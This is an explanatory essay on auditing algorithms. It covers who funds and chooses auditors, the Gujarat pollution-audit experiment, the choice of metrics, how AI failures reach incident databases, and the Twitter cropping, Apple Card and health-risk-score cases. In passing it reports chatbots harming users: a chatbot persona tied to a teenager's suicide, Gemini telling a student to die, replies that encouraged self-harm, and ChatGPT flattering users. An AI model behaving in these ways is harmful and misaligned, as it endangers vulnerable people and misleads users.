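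Several news outlets accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms for bias, said that turning ORCAA's thoughtful analysis into marketing undermined the whole field. HireVue replied that it had made the report available and that its press release had specified the scenario audited. It said that it had been open to any type of audit and had not limited the auditors' access, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use. O'Neil told The Markup that ORCAA could not comment. Outsiders therefore can't tell who narrowed the audit, but HireVue controlled how the public heard about it. HireVue later commissioned broader audits, announced in 2023, for bias by race, gender and combinations of the two across several job levels. It promised to put the results on its website.

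Pymetrics, whose software assesses job applicants through simple games, got a more technical audit. In the summer of 2020, researchers from Northeastern University checked whether its source code tested each model against the four-fifths rule and retrained it until it passed, as the company claimed. *Who audits the auditors* reports that the researchers found the code largely free of social bias but did not test whether the software picked the best applicants. Pymetrics' chief executive, Frida Polli, told HR Brew in 2022 that a study of that question was under review for publication.

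Raji and colleagues object that this "cooperative audit" allowed pymetrics to help frame the questions. The academic paper about it, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, has four authors from Northeastern and four from pymetrics, including Polli. The findings may still be right, and reading the code gave the auditors evidence that an uninvited outsider could not have obtained. But Wilson, Mislove and colleagues explain in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the main test used the measure pymetrics already applied to its own models, and the imaginary hospital group's filter would have passed that test too.

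A company that retrains a model until it passes may also end up with a biased model that passed by luck. If a biased model has a 20 per cent chance of passing, and the company tests ten equally biased versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Testing the chosen model again on fresh data greatly reduces this risk.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollutants and report to the state regulator. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules and left the others to choose and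 pay their auditors as before.

The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A common pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. The other plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit cost in most of them.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
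- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance.

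The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement can't be due simply to more honest firms joining the scheme.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which ordered or threatened closure in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just above the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour where the plants expected punishment.

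The experiment can't show which parts mattered most because they came as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised that part. The hired auditor's arithmetic suggests that the repeat visits mattered too. If a false report has a 20 per cent chance of exposure instead of 5 per cent, the penalty needed to deter it falls from $200,000 to $50,000. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator reformed its system in 2015 to require random assignment, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the reform also included a predetermined fee.

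Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. The evaluators would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures. Some of those proposing the fund work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from it, but the Gujarat results support the basic idea.

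It is uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to audits of algorithms, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it. Algorithms often have neither, so two honest auditors may disagree. Gujarat also had dozens of firms that could do the audits, and a visit took about a day, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how the company's systems work. For complex cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year. Repeat checks would also require the company to keep the tested version available. OpenAI, for example, had shut down the main model in the Hugging Face attack before METR's investigators could query it.

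Auditors in both settings face the same pressure to please a client, so assigning and paying hired AI auditors independently should make them more honest, though perhaps by less than 80 per cent. It would do little for academics, journalists and campaigners who test systems uninvited, because the organisations they audit don't choose them and their difficulty is finding funding.

### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

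An honest auditor with secure funding can still mislead by choosing what to report. Suppose that in the imaginary hospital group's full year, 1,500 of the 3,000 women and 600 of the 1,000 men who applied were qualified, and that the filter let through 1,350 of the qualified women and 540 of the qualified men. It also let through 450 unqualified women and 160 unqualified men. Anyone with these records can calculate four reasonable measures:

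| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants rejected | 40% | 30% |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 10% | 10% |
| Share of unqualified applicants let through | 30% | 40% |
| Share of those let through who were qualified | 75% | 77% |

A critic could truthfully report that the filter rejected women a third more often than men, or that it passed unqualified men at a higher rate than unqualified women, and the hospital group could just as truthfully reply that qualified women and men were equally likely to pass. The pass rate among qualified applicants is arguably the most important of these measures for a hiring filter, but it depends on who decided which applicants were qualified.

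Running several tests makes it more likely that critics and companies will each get a result that suits them by chance. A critic who runs ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level on a system that treats everyone alike has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If a company runs ten independent tests on a system with ten real gaps, and each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting its gap, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one test finds nothing. Both figures are too high for most real audits, because measures calculated from the same decisions usually move together, but both sides are still tempted to report only the results that suit them.

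A company can also test too few cases. With 100 applicants in each group instead of about 900, the chance of detecting a gap between rejection rates of 20 and 15 per cent falls from 80 per cent to about 15. If a company wants to announce that it found no significant difference, a small test is cheaper and more likely to produce that result. Critics who want to show a significant difference need either a large sample or a large gap, so those without much money have another reason to look for conspicuous failures.

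Companies can also choose which version of a system to show. Suppose a company privately tests 25 equally good variants of a model, whose scores differ only by chance, and publishes only the best score. That score would typically be about two standard deviations above the average, so readers would overestimate the model.

A good result on one question can also draw attention away from another. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" when tested with a method that the American Civil Liberties Union had used on facial recognition. Even if true, the claim had no bearing on the main complaint against Clearview, which was how it had obtained people's photographs.

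The usual remedy is for auditors to commit to a metric, a baseline and a sample size before they see any results, and to explain any later change. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators bid for work by submitting such a plan, and that the fund pay them only if they follow it or justify any departures. Uninvited auditors have no funder to enforce a plan, but they can publish one voluntarily, along with the results of every test they ran.

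## How some failures reach the public and others do not

An algorithm can do a lot of harm without anyone outside the organisation that runs it finding out. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages that a failure must pass before it appears in a public incident database, which collects reported cases of harm done by AI systems. Two failures of the imaginary hospital group's hiring filter would fare very differently at these stages.

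| Stage | The rejected nurse | The higher rejection rate for women |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: somebody notices the harm | She reads the rejection message | No applicant sees anyone else's result |
| Attribution: people recognise it as an algorithm's failure | No recruiter who had read her CV would say she lacked nursing experience | A rejected woman may assume that other applicants were better |
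| Recording: a record exists and survives | She takes a screenshot | The hospital group holds the only full records and may delete them |
| Reporting: the record reaches somebody who publishes it | She posts it, and a journalist calls | The hospital group has no reason to publish its figures |
| Capture: a database picks up the report | A reader submits the article | There is no article to submit |
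| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | One event harmed one person | Editors who want separate events may leave out a statistical difference |

The public could hear about the nurse after the fourth stage. The last two stages still matter because researchers use the databases to study which harms AI causes. A failure that drops out at either stage may be missing from later research even if a newspaper covered it.

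### Why small disadvantages grow

Mengesha and colleagues say that the biases at these stages multiply, but they give no probabilities, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that one kind of failure has a 0.9 chance of passing each stage, provided it passed the one before. Its chance of passing all six is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. A kind with a 0.5 chance at each stage has a 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent, chance of passing all six. If 1,000 failures of each kind happened, the database would contain about 531 of the first and 16 of the second. A reader who assumed the database was representative would conclude that 97 per cent of failures were of the first kind, when the true share was half.

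Improving one stage does little for failures that rarely reach the database. If editors searched harder and raised the chance of capture from 0.5 to 0.9, the database would still contain only 2.8 per cent of these failures. But a single stage with a low chance of success can keep out most failures that would probably pass the others. If the chance is 0.9 at each of five stages and 0.1 at the sixth, only 6 per cent of failures reach the database.

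The same advantage often helps at several stages, which makes the failures that reach the public even more alike. Suppose there are six stages, and half of all failures have a 0.9 chance of passing each one while the other half have a 0.5 chance. About 27 per cent would pass all six, nearly all of them from the first half. Averaging the two chances gives 0.7, and 0.7⁶ is only 12 per cent. So researchers can't estimate an average for each stage separately and multiply the results.

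### What helps a failure through

Conspicuous failures tend to share five properties. One person can see the failure without comparing cases. Anyone can repeat it, so a journalist can check the story in a minute, and it can be described in a single sentence. It fits a kind of wrong that people already recognize, such as racism or sexism, so nobody has to be persuaded that it matters. Finally, it has an identifiable victim, who can complain, give interviews or sue. Mengesha and colleagues similarly describe the incidents most likely to enter a database as acute, dramatic, new and clearly due to AI, and as harming individuals who speak English and have the means to make themselves heard.

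A failure doesn't need all five to reach the public. In 2025 a weapons detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this case in its study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Nobody outside the school could easily repeat the mistake, but everything else about it made it easy to report.

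Differences between groups have almost none of these properties. In its full year, the hospital group's filter rejected 1,200 of 3,000 women, 300 more than it would have rejected at the men's rate of 30 per cent. No woman can show that she was one of those 300, because nobody can say which of the 1,200 they were. The finding also takes more than a sentence to defend, because the hospital group can answer that more women applied for the posts in intensive care.

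Jiao and colleagues point out that a long exchange with a chatbot can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold. They describe a fourteen-year-old who talked to a chatbot persona for months and then died by suicide. This case became public because of the death. A reporter would have little to write about if a child only grew dependent on a chatbot and did worse at school.

Wrongly withheld offers are probably the hardest failures to notice, because the people who lose out never see the offer. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found that Facebook showed a job advertisement for Domino's drivers to a larger share of men than a similar one for Instacart. The women who never saw the Domino's advertisement had nothing they could screenshot as evidence.

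Whether a failure reaches the public also depends on whether people know that an algorithm is involved. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations withdrew harmful algorithms faster when they were in consumer products than when officials used them to make decisions about other people. Chatbot users know what they are talking to, but the city of Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public learned that it existed.

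A broad pattern can still become public if its victims keep their own records. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found both incidents in incident databases. Unlike Gemini's message, the loss of traffic would not have been visible in any single search. News outlets can notice such a loss because they count their own visitors, but job applicants have no comparable record.

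### What the incident databases contain

Two of the best-known databases depend mainly on news. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database held 1,460 incidents in 2026, and 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors send in articles they happen to read, so the contents depend heavily on the reading habits of about a hundred people. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which held 9,218 incidents, uses language models to find them in news articles. It groups articles about the same event only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a lawsuit or a long feature months later may become a new entry.

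Some failures also get far more coverage than others. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found between one and 58 reports for each. They warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, so they use the database to study how people respond to failures rather than how often failures occur.

Companies add little to the record themselves. Since the database's editors began to tag official responses in 2023, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have had one, according to Richards and colleagues. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents from three databases to company filings with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them. Omitting an incident is not necessarily a failing, since a company has to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable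 investor. Still, a failure usually becomes public only if an outsider reports it, and harms to the public at large, such as the spread of disinformation, rarely give any one person a legal claim. Allmendinger and colleagues also note that the databases leave out unreported incidents and over-represent those involving large, English-speaking companies.

The study of incidents involving children shows how this affects which harms are recorded. The most common type was sexualised images or other sexualisation of a child, with 316 incidents. Jiao and colleagues caution that this count doesn't show that sexualisation is more common than emotional dependence or subtle persuasion, which build up in private and seldom produce an event that anyone can report. Some slow harms were recorded, including addiction or compulsive use in 79 incidents, but none of the 1,331 incidents were coded as desensitisation,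 although the coding scheme had a category for it.

One study lets us compare the records with an estimate of what they leave out. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users in the United States sought support. They started with the number of people who use chatbots each week. OpenAI had stated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results from which the researchers could work out roughly how often its models responded badly. Applying these figures to all chatbots, they estimated 2.4 million conversations with a bad response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. For 2025, they found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database, six of which described individual people. They found 77 in the OECD's monitor,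 but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

A bad response is not the same as an injury, and most of the 4 million conversations probably led to none, so nobody should expect a database to list them all. The estimate also assumes that every chatbot behaves like OpenAI's. Still, the comparison shows how badly a count of records can mislead. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. Over the same period, the estimated number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60 to 33 per cent. Somebody who watched only the entries would think that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user, when they had probably become safer, although more people got a bad response. ("Probably" is about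 right. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in their inputs, more use combined with less harm per use had a probability of only 59 per cent.)

The estimate depends on figures that OpenAI chose to publish. No outsider could have worked out the prevalence from news reports, however many there were.

### How users search

Ordinary users see a system's outputs every day, so they can easily notice conspicuous failures. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) studied four user-driven audits and found that such audits tend to go through similar phases. Somebody notices a problem and tells others, who suggest explanations and test them. Sometimes the company fixes the problem, though many audits stop earlier. In one of the four, small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp treated them worse if they did not buy its advertising, and they investigated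 together.

Users can find problems that experts don't think to test for. Shen and colleagues cite a team that spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in its image captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. It had not thought to test for religious bias, but a worshipper at a mosque could see that the caption was wrong without an audit plan.

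DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, recruited 23 users of varied backgrounds to study how people search for harmful algorithmic behaviour. Each first looked for harmful results on Google Images while thinking aloud. For the next 14 days they recorded any harmful algorithmic behaviour they found, and groups of them later met to discuss some of the cases. The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. The participants found most of the biases the researchers had expected and some they had not. For example, the researchers had chosen weddings as a search topic partly because the results lacked same-sex couples, and many participants pointed out that the results also lacked disabled people.

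Most participants drew on their own experience of bias, or on that of people close to them. One plus-size participant noticed that pictures of groups contained few larger bodies, and also searched for "gamer" after talking to a partner about how few video game players were women. Such experience helps users find harms they know, but it also directs their searches towards harms they expect. DeVos and colleagues found that some participants searched for a term because they expected a bias, then concluded with little or no evidence that they had been right. Participants could also disagree about the same search. For "beautiful woman", one thought every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone.

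The participants were often aware of these limits. Ten of them said it was hard to know whether a bias was really there. One group, discussing a report that YouTube recommended mostly videos by men to people learning game design, sensibly asked about the user's gender, age, search history and advertising settings, which a screenshot doesn't show.

The diaries also give a rough idea of how hard it is to attribute harm to an algorithm. The researchers had asked specifically for harmful behaviour by algorithms, yet only 84 of the 160 reports included any evidence or suggestion that an algorithm was involved. Some participants may have thought the algorithm's role too obvious to mention. But people outside such a study are even less likely to suspect an algorithm.

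Two features of the study probably made users look better at spotting bias than they would be elsewhere. Google Images shows results in a grid, so one person can see at a glance that nearly all the engineers on a page are men. DeVos and colleagues acknowledge that patterns may be much less visible on other systems. A hiring filter, for example, shows each applicant only one decision. The study also paid participants $5 for each report, up to $30, which gave them a reason to keep looking. Twice as many women as men took part, even though the researchers invited every man who filled in the recruitment form, and nobody who applied was "very conservative". If the volunteers for user-driven audits are a similar mix of people, the biases that worry other people will get less attention.

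### What people do once a failure is public

After one user finds a failure, others still have to hear about it. Li, Kingsley and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets about four such cases for *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). The first was Twitter's photo cropping, which seemed to favour white faces. The second was the Apple Card, which gave some husbands much higher credit limits than their wives. The third was ImageNet Roulette, an art project in which a model trained on a well-known image collection labelled people's uploaded photographs, often offensively. The fourth was Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as old European paintings and often turned people of colour white.

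The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand according to what each contributed, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier was 88 per cent accurate.

| | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11,323 | 2,813 | 1,440 | 2,408 |
| People who tweeted more than once | 6% | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| Explanations or ideas for tests | 6% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
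| Evidence | 10% | 52% | 73% | 4% |
| Sharing news and information | 5% | 31% | 18% | 85% |
| Emotional reactions | 69% | 13% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Social or technical context | 8% | 3% | 1% | 11% |

These Twitter discussions were a very inefficient way to measure a pattern. Most people posted once and left, and few suggested an explanation or a test. The high share of evidence for Portrait AI is misleading, because many of those users were just sharing their portraits. The tweets were also spread across 883 to 2,233 separate conversations in each case, so people with a useful example often did not know that others had found the same thing.

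Li and colleagues argue that outraged tweets and shared articles can work well as a way of getting a response, because they draw attention to a case and bring in journalists, companies and regulators. The people who posted most were seldom those whose tweets got the most attention. In three of the four cases, only one account was in both the ten that posted most and the ten with the most likes and retweets. In the Apple Card case, the ten accounts with the most likes and retweets had a median of about 123,000 followers, compared with about 2,700 for the ten that posted most.

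Portrait AI shows that a failure can be easy to see and still get little publicity. Anyone with the app could reproduce the failure and describe it in a sentence, and the Android version alone had more than a million installations. But no celebrity took it up and few newspapers covered it. The developer added an apology to the app's description and promised to fix the problem "soon", but nothing had changed when Li and colleagues wrote, more than two years after the first complaints. In each of the other three cases, which all had plenty of press, something changed or an authority investigated. Four cases that the researchers chose partly for their visibility can't prove that publicity made the difference, but they fit that explanation better than one based on how serious the failures were.

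### Do audits mainly find conspicuous failures?

The claim is wrong as a description of academic work. Most of the studies in both reviews of the field (Bandy's and Urman and colleagues') used scraping or sock puppets, and an auditor who wanted only a shocking example would not need to collect thousands of search results.

Audits of broad patterns, which a single screenshot cannot show, have also had large effects. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which ended with the algorithm's withdrawal in at least one place, and call large-scale audits "highly effective". Many organisations cited *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial facial analysis, when they later restricted facial recognition. The health software company Epic rebuilt its sepsis prediction model, which several hundred US hospitals had used, after independent investigations revealed flaws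 in it. As described earlier, Missouri revised its home-care algorithm after outsiders estimated how many people would lose their care.

This is good evidence that measured patterns can change what organisations do, but the 24 withdrawals out of 40 don't show how often this happens. Johnson and colleagues found many of their cases in incident databases and chose those with enough public information to reconstruct events, so they were unlikely to include an audit that everybody ignored. They also did not compare campaigns that had a large audit with similar campaigns that lacked one.

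The same study also found that companies were much more likely to respond promptly to criticism that had spread widely online. Zoom, for example, did not respond to users' complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin until one of the tweets went viral. Press coverage could have the same effect on a government. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool to predict the risk of child maltreatment, and decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story. Campaigns that had to go through the courts took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement.

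The thesis is more convincing as a claim about what the public hears, though part of it is still inference. Researchers have measured how the incident databases get their material, how few incidents companies acknowledge and how unevenly the press covers them. Nobody has measured how likely a failure is to pass each of the six stages, or compared that likelihood between salient failures and broad patterns. To do so, researchers would need a list of failures compiled regardless of publicity, such as a company's full log of complaints and internal test results, and would have to check how many became public. The self-harm estimate comes closest, but it covers one kind of failure and includes no broad pattern for comparison.

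Publicity may also influence which patterns auditors measure. Bandy found that a successful audit starts from a behaviour the auditor already suspects, and a conspicuous failure is an obvious reason for suspicion. According to Shen and colleagues, Latanya Sweeney began her study of arrest-record advertisements after an ordinary Google search linked her own name to an arrest record. Researchers measured racial and gender bias in Twitter's cropping after users had posted examples. In both cases a conspicuous failure led to a systematic audit, which is a strong reason to take individual examples seriously.

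Auditors probably tend to miss patterns that produce no conspicuous individual errors. Suppose a hospital group's hiring filter gave women slightly lower scores but never rejected anyone for an absurd reason. No applicant would have an absurd rejection to report, and an auditor choosing among hundreds of hiring systems would have no particular reason to start with that one.

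## Four cases: conspicuous failures and measured patterns compared

Public complaints about a system sometimes lead to a large measurement of it, and comparing the two shows how far to trust a few conspicuous examples. Three of the cases here allow this comparison, and the fourth is a broad pattern that nobody had complained about. The cases illustrate how the two kinds of evidence can differ, but not how often they disagree, because most complaints never lead to a large measurement and these three were unusually famous.

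| Case | The complaint | The larger measurement | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's image cropping, 2020–21 | Previews favoured white faces and women's bodies | 10,000 pairs of photographs for each comparison | Twitter, and later anyone who downloaded its code |
| Apple Card, 2019–21 | Wives got far lower credit limits than their husbands | Nearly 400,000 applicants | The bank, and a regulator that examined its data |
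| A US health-risk score, 2019 | None | 49,618 patients | Researchers working with a hospital that used the score |
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025–26 | The chatbot praised almost any idea | 11 models compared with human answers | Anyone who could send the models questions |

### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018 Twitter began using a machine learning model to crop the photographs in people's timelines. The model, trained on recordings of people's eye movements, gave each point in a picture a "saliency" score, which predicted how likely people were to look there. Twitter centred the crop on the highest-scoring point.

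Li and colleagues recount that in September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague, and the preview kept showing Madland. Other users then devised their own tests. The best known was a long strip with Barack Obama's face at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other and white space between them, so that the preview had room for only one. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at.

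Anyone could repeat this test, which made it convincing, but repeating it added little evidence. The model always chose the highest-scoring point, so the same picture always produced the same crop. If McConnell's photograph scored only slightly higher than Obama's, the crop would show McConnell every time, and a thousand repetitions would still only provide evidence about those two photographs.

Vinay Prabhu, a researcher on algorithmic bias, quickly ran a larger test on Twitter with standardised portraits on plain white backgrounds. Gizmodo (2020) reported that the previews showed the Black face in 52 of 92 trials. A fair coin tossed 92 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so the test was no real evidence of a preference either way. Gizmodo called the result surprising and gave more weight to the many informal examples that pointed the other way. But people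 looking for bias had little reason to post pictures that didn't show it. Prabhu worried instead that people were already using the 92 trials as proof that the algorithm was not racist, as he told VentureBeat in *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*.

Twitter had also tested the model before launch. According to its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company ran 200 trials for each pair of groups and found no racial or gender bias. That test was too small to be reassuring, because it would have had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a bias if the model had chosen white faces 54 per cent of the time.

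Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a much larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They sorted photographs of celebrities into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings of these groups, they put a random photograph from each group side by side 10,000 times and recorded which one contained the point the model scored highest. The Express Tribune reported that the overall results differed from parity (50 per cent) by 8 points in favour of women and 4 points in favour of white people, so the model chose the woman about 58 per cent of the time and the white person about 54 per cent. The model chose white women over Black men 63.5 per cent of the time.

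The users were right that the model favoured white faces, but the preference was small on average. The model favoured women over men more strongly, which users could not have learned from a picture of Obama and McConnell because both are men.

Even these figures depend on which photographs were used. The margin of error, plus or minus one percentage point, accounts only for the random pairing, and all the pairs came from the same 2,788 photographs, of which only 213 showed white women. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of side by side, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women over Black women shrank, while the preference for women over men remained. They tentatively suggest that lighter skin stands out more against the dark backgrounds common in these pictures, which would fit Prabhu's result on white backgrounds.

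The second complaint was that Twitter cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, all tall enough that many would show the whole body. The results seemed to refute the complaint, because the crop missed the head in at most three photographs of each sex. When it did miss, the model had usually picked out something like the number on a sports shirt.

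But the complaint was about a particular kind of photograph. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, noticed that the pictures users had posted showed women at red-carpet events, in front of walls covered in logos. They collected 336 photographs of this kind and ran them through Twitter's model, which cropped 138 of them, or 41 per cent, to the body. The point the model scored highest was often on a logo. Apple's cropping tool kept the face in every photograph, and Google's cut into the face in only three.

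The 3 per cent figure comes from general photographs of celebrities, and the 41 per cent figure comes only from photographs of the kind that caused the problem, so neither measures how common such crops were on Twitter. The 336 photographs also included no men, so they can't show whether Twitter cropped men in the same way. Yee and colleagues had found the same pattern for both sexes, which suggests that the model was responding to text and logos rather than to women's bodies.

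Prabhu and colleagues also recreated the format of the Obama and McConnell picture, using 3,000 strips of standardised faces. In the 2,000 strips that paired a Black face with a white one, the white face won 1,395 times, or 70 per cent. Most of these wins came from white women, who beat Black women by 409 to 91 and Black men by 448 to 52. White men beat Black men by only 294 to 206 and narrowly lost to Black women.

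In the format the users had chosen, the racial preference was much stronger than in Twitter's own study. However, Prabhu and colleagues found that changing the picture's shape, lighting or background could transform the results, and they warn that this made it easy to produce any result one wanted. No single number can describe the model's bias, because it depends on which pictures people upload. Twitter was in the best position to find out how biased the model was in practice, since it had its users' pictures. In a separate *Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"*, Prabhu objects that the company did not test the many badly cropped examples its users had collected and refused to share the list of photographs it did use.

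Twitter's study was internal, but the company published the code and gave outsiders a way to run the model, which made the later tests possible. At the time of the complaints, users could see only the previews.

The measurements had little influence on the remedy. On 1 October 2020, two weeks after the complaints began and months before it published its study, Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping. In May 2021 it stopped cropping photographs of standard shapes. Yee and colleagues supported the change because even a model that chose every group equally often would still decide how people appeared in their own posts. In *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*, Twitter likewise concluded that people should make this decision themselves.

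### Apple Card

In November 2019, software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times the credit limit of his wife, Jamie Hansson. They filed joint tax returns, and her credit score was higher than his. Dozens of people then described similar experiences, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose limit was ten times his wife's (Telford, 2019, *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs*). Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

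Nobody had checked that the husbands' and wives' credit records matched, so the couples could not be treated like pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name. Lenders judge each person's own credit record, and two people who share a home and a bank account can have very different records. The complaints also didn't show how often, among all couples, the wife had the lower limit. A husband whose wife had the higher limit had little reason to join a discussion about discrimination against women.

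New York State's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, could examine evidence that the users could not. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), staff reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York who applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints.

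The regulator found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It concluded there was no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through neutral rules with unequal results. When the regulator asked about the complaints it had received, the bank could explain each decision by factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores from their partners, and in some couples only one person's name was on the mortgage.

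The regulator used regression, a standard statistical method for comparing groups while holding other factors equal. In its simplest form, the calculation would look like this:

credit limit = a + b × woman + c × credit characteristics

Here "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, c reflects how much the credit characteristics matter, and a is a constant. The important number is b, the average difference between women and men with the same credit characteristics. If b is close to zero, the bank does not seem to penalise women for being women. With nearly 400,000 applicants, chance is unlikely to hide a large difference, so such a result is strong evidence against the allegation in the viral posts.

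But b can be zero even if women get much lower limits on average. Suppose a bank gives everyone with a long credit record a limit of $10,000 and everyone with a short one $2,000. If 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women have long records, the average limit is $6,800 for men and $5,200 for women. In the regression, b would be zero because the difference in credit records accounts for the whole $1,600 gap.

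Whether that gap is unfair depends partly on why fewer women have long records. A couple who put the mortgage in the husband's name improve his record but not hers, even if they pay it off together. The regulator says that credit scores can carry past discrimination into present decisions even when lenders obey the law, and it calls unequal access to credit a systemic problem.

The test also can't show that the same credit record predicts the same risk for men and women. Telford quotes Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, as saying that women are better credit risks than men when income and other factors are equal. If Klein is right, a bank that treats identical records identically will underestimate women's creditworthiness. And an average over all applicants can't rule out unfair treatment of a small subgroup, such as recently widowed women.

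Outsiders can't check how similar the outcomes were either, because the regulator's report does not give the size of the remaining difference, the average limits for women and men, or a full list of the characteristics in the regression. Readers still have to take a good deal on trust, though the regulator is more independent than the bank.

The complaint was right that there were large differences between spouses and that customer service staff could not explain them. The regulator criticised this lack of transparency and a rule that made new customers wait six months before asking for a higher limit. The bank dropped that rule after the outcry. It and Apple later published an explanation of how they assessed applications and started a programme to help rejected applicants improve their credit. So the viral posts improved the service for many customers, although the investigation did not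 support their main claim.

### A health-risk score that patients never saw

Telford's article about Apple Card also included one sentence on a study of racial bias in health care that had been published less than three weeks earlier. That bias had probably affected far more people than the credit limits of a few well-off couples did, but no patient had been able to post about it.

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as specially trained nurses and additional appointments. They choose the patients using commercial software that gives each one a risk score. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

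In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used tool of this kind. They worked with a large academic hospital that used it, and had no contact with the tool's maker until they had finished. They obtained three things for each of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients: the risk score, the insurance data used to calculate it, and medical records showing how ill the patient turned out to be. They also knew what the tool was designed to predict. Outsiders rarely get this much information, and here it came from a customer rather than the maker.

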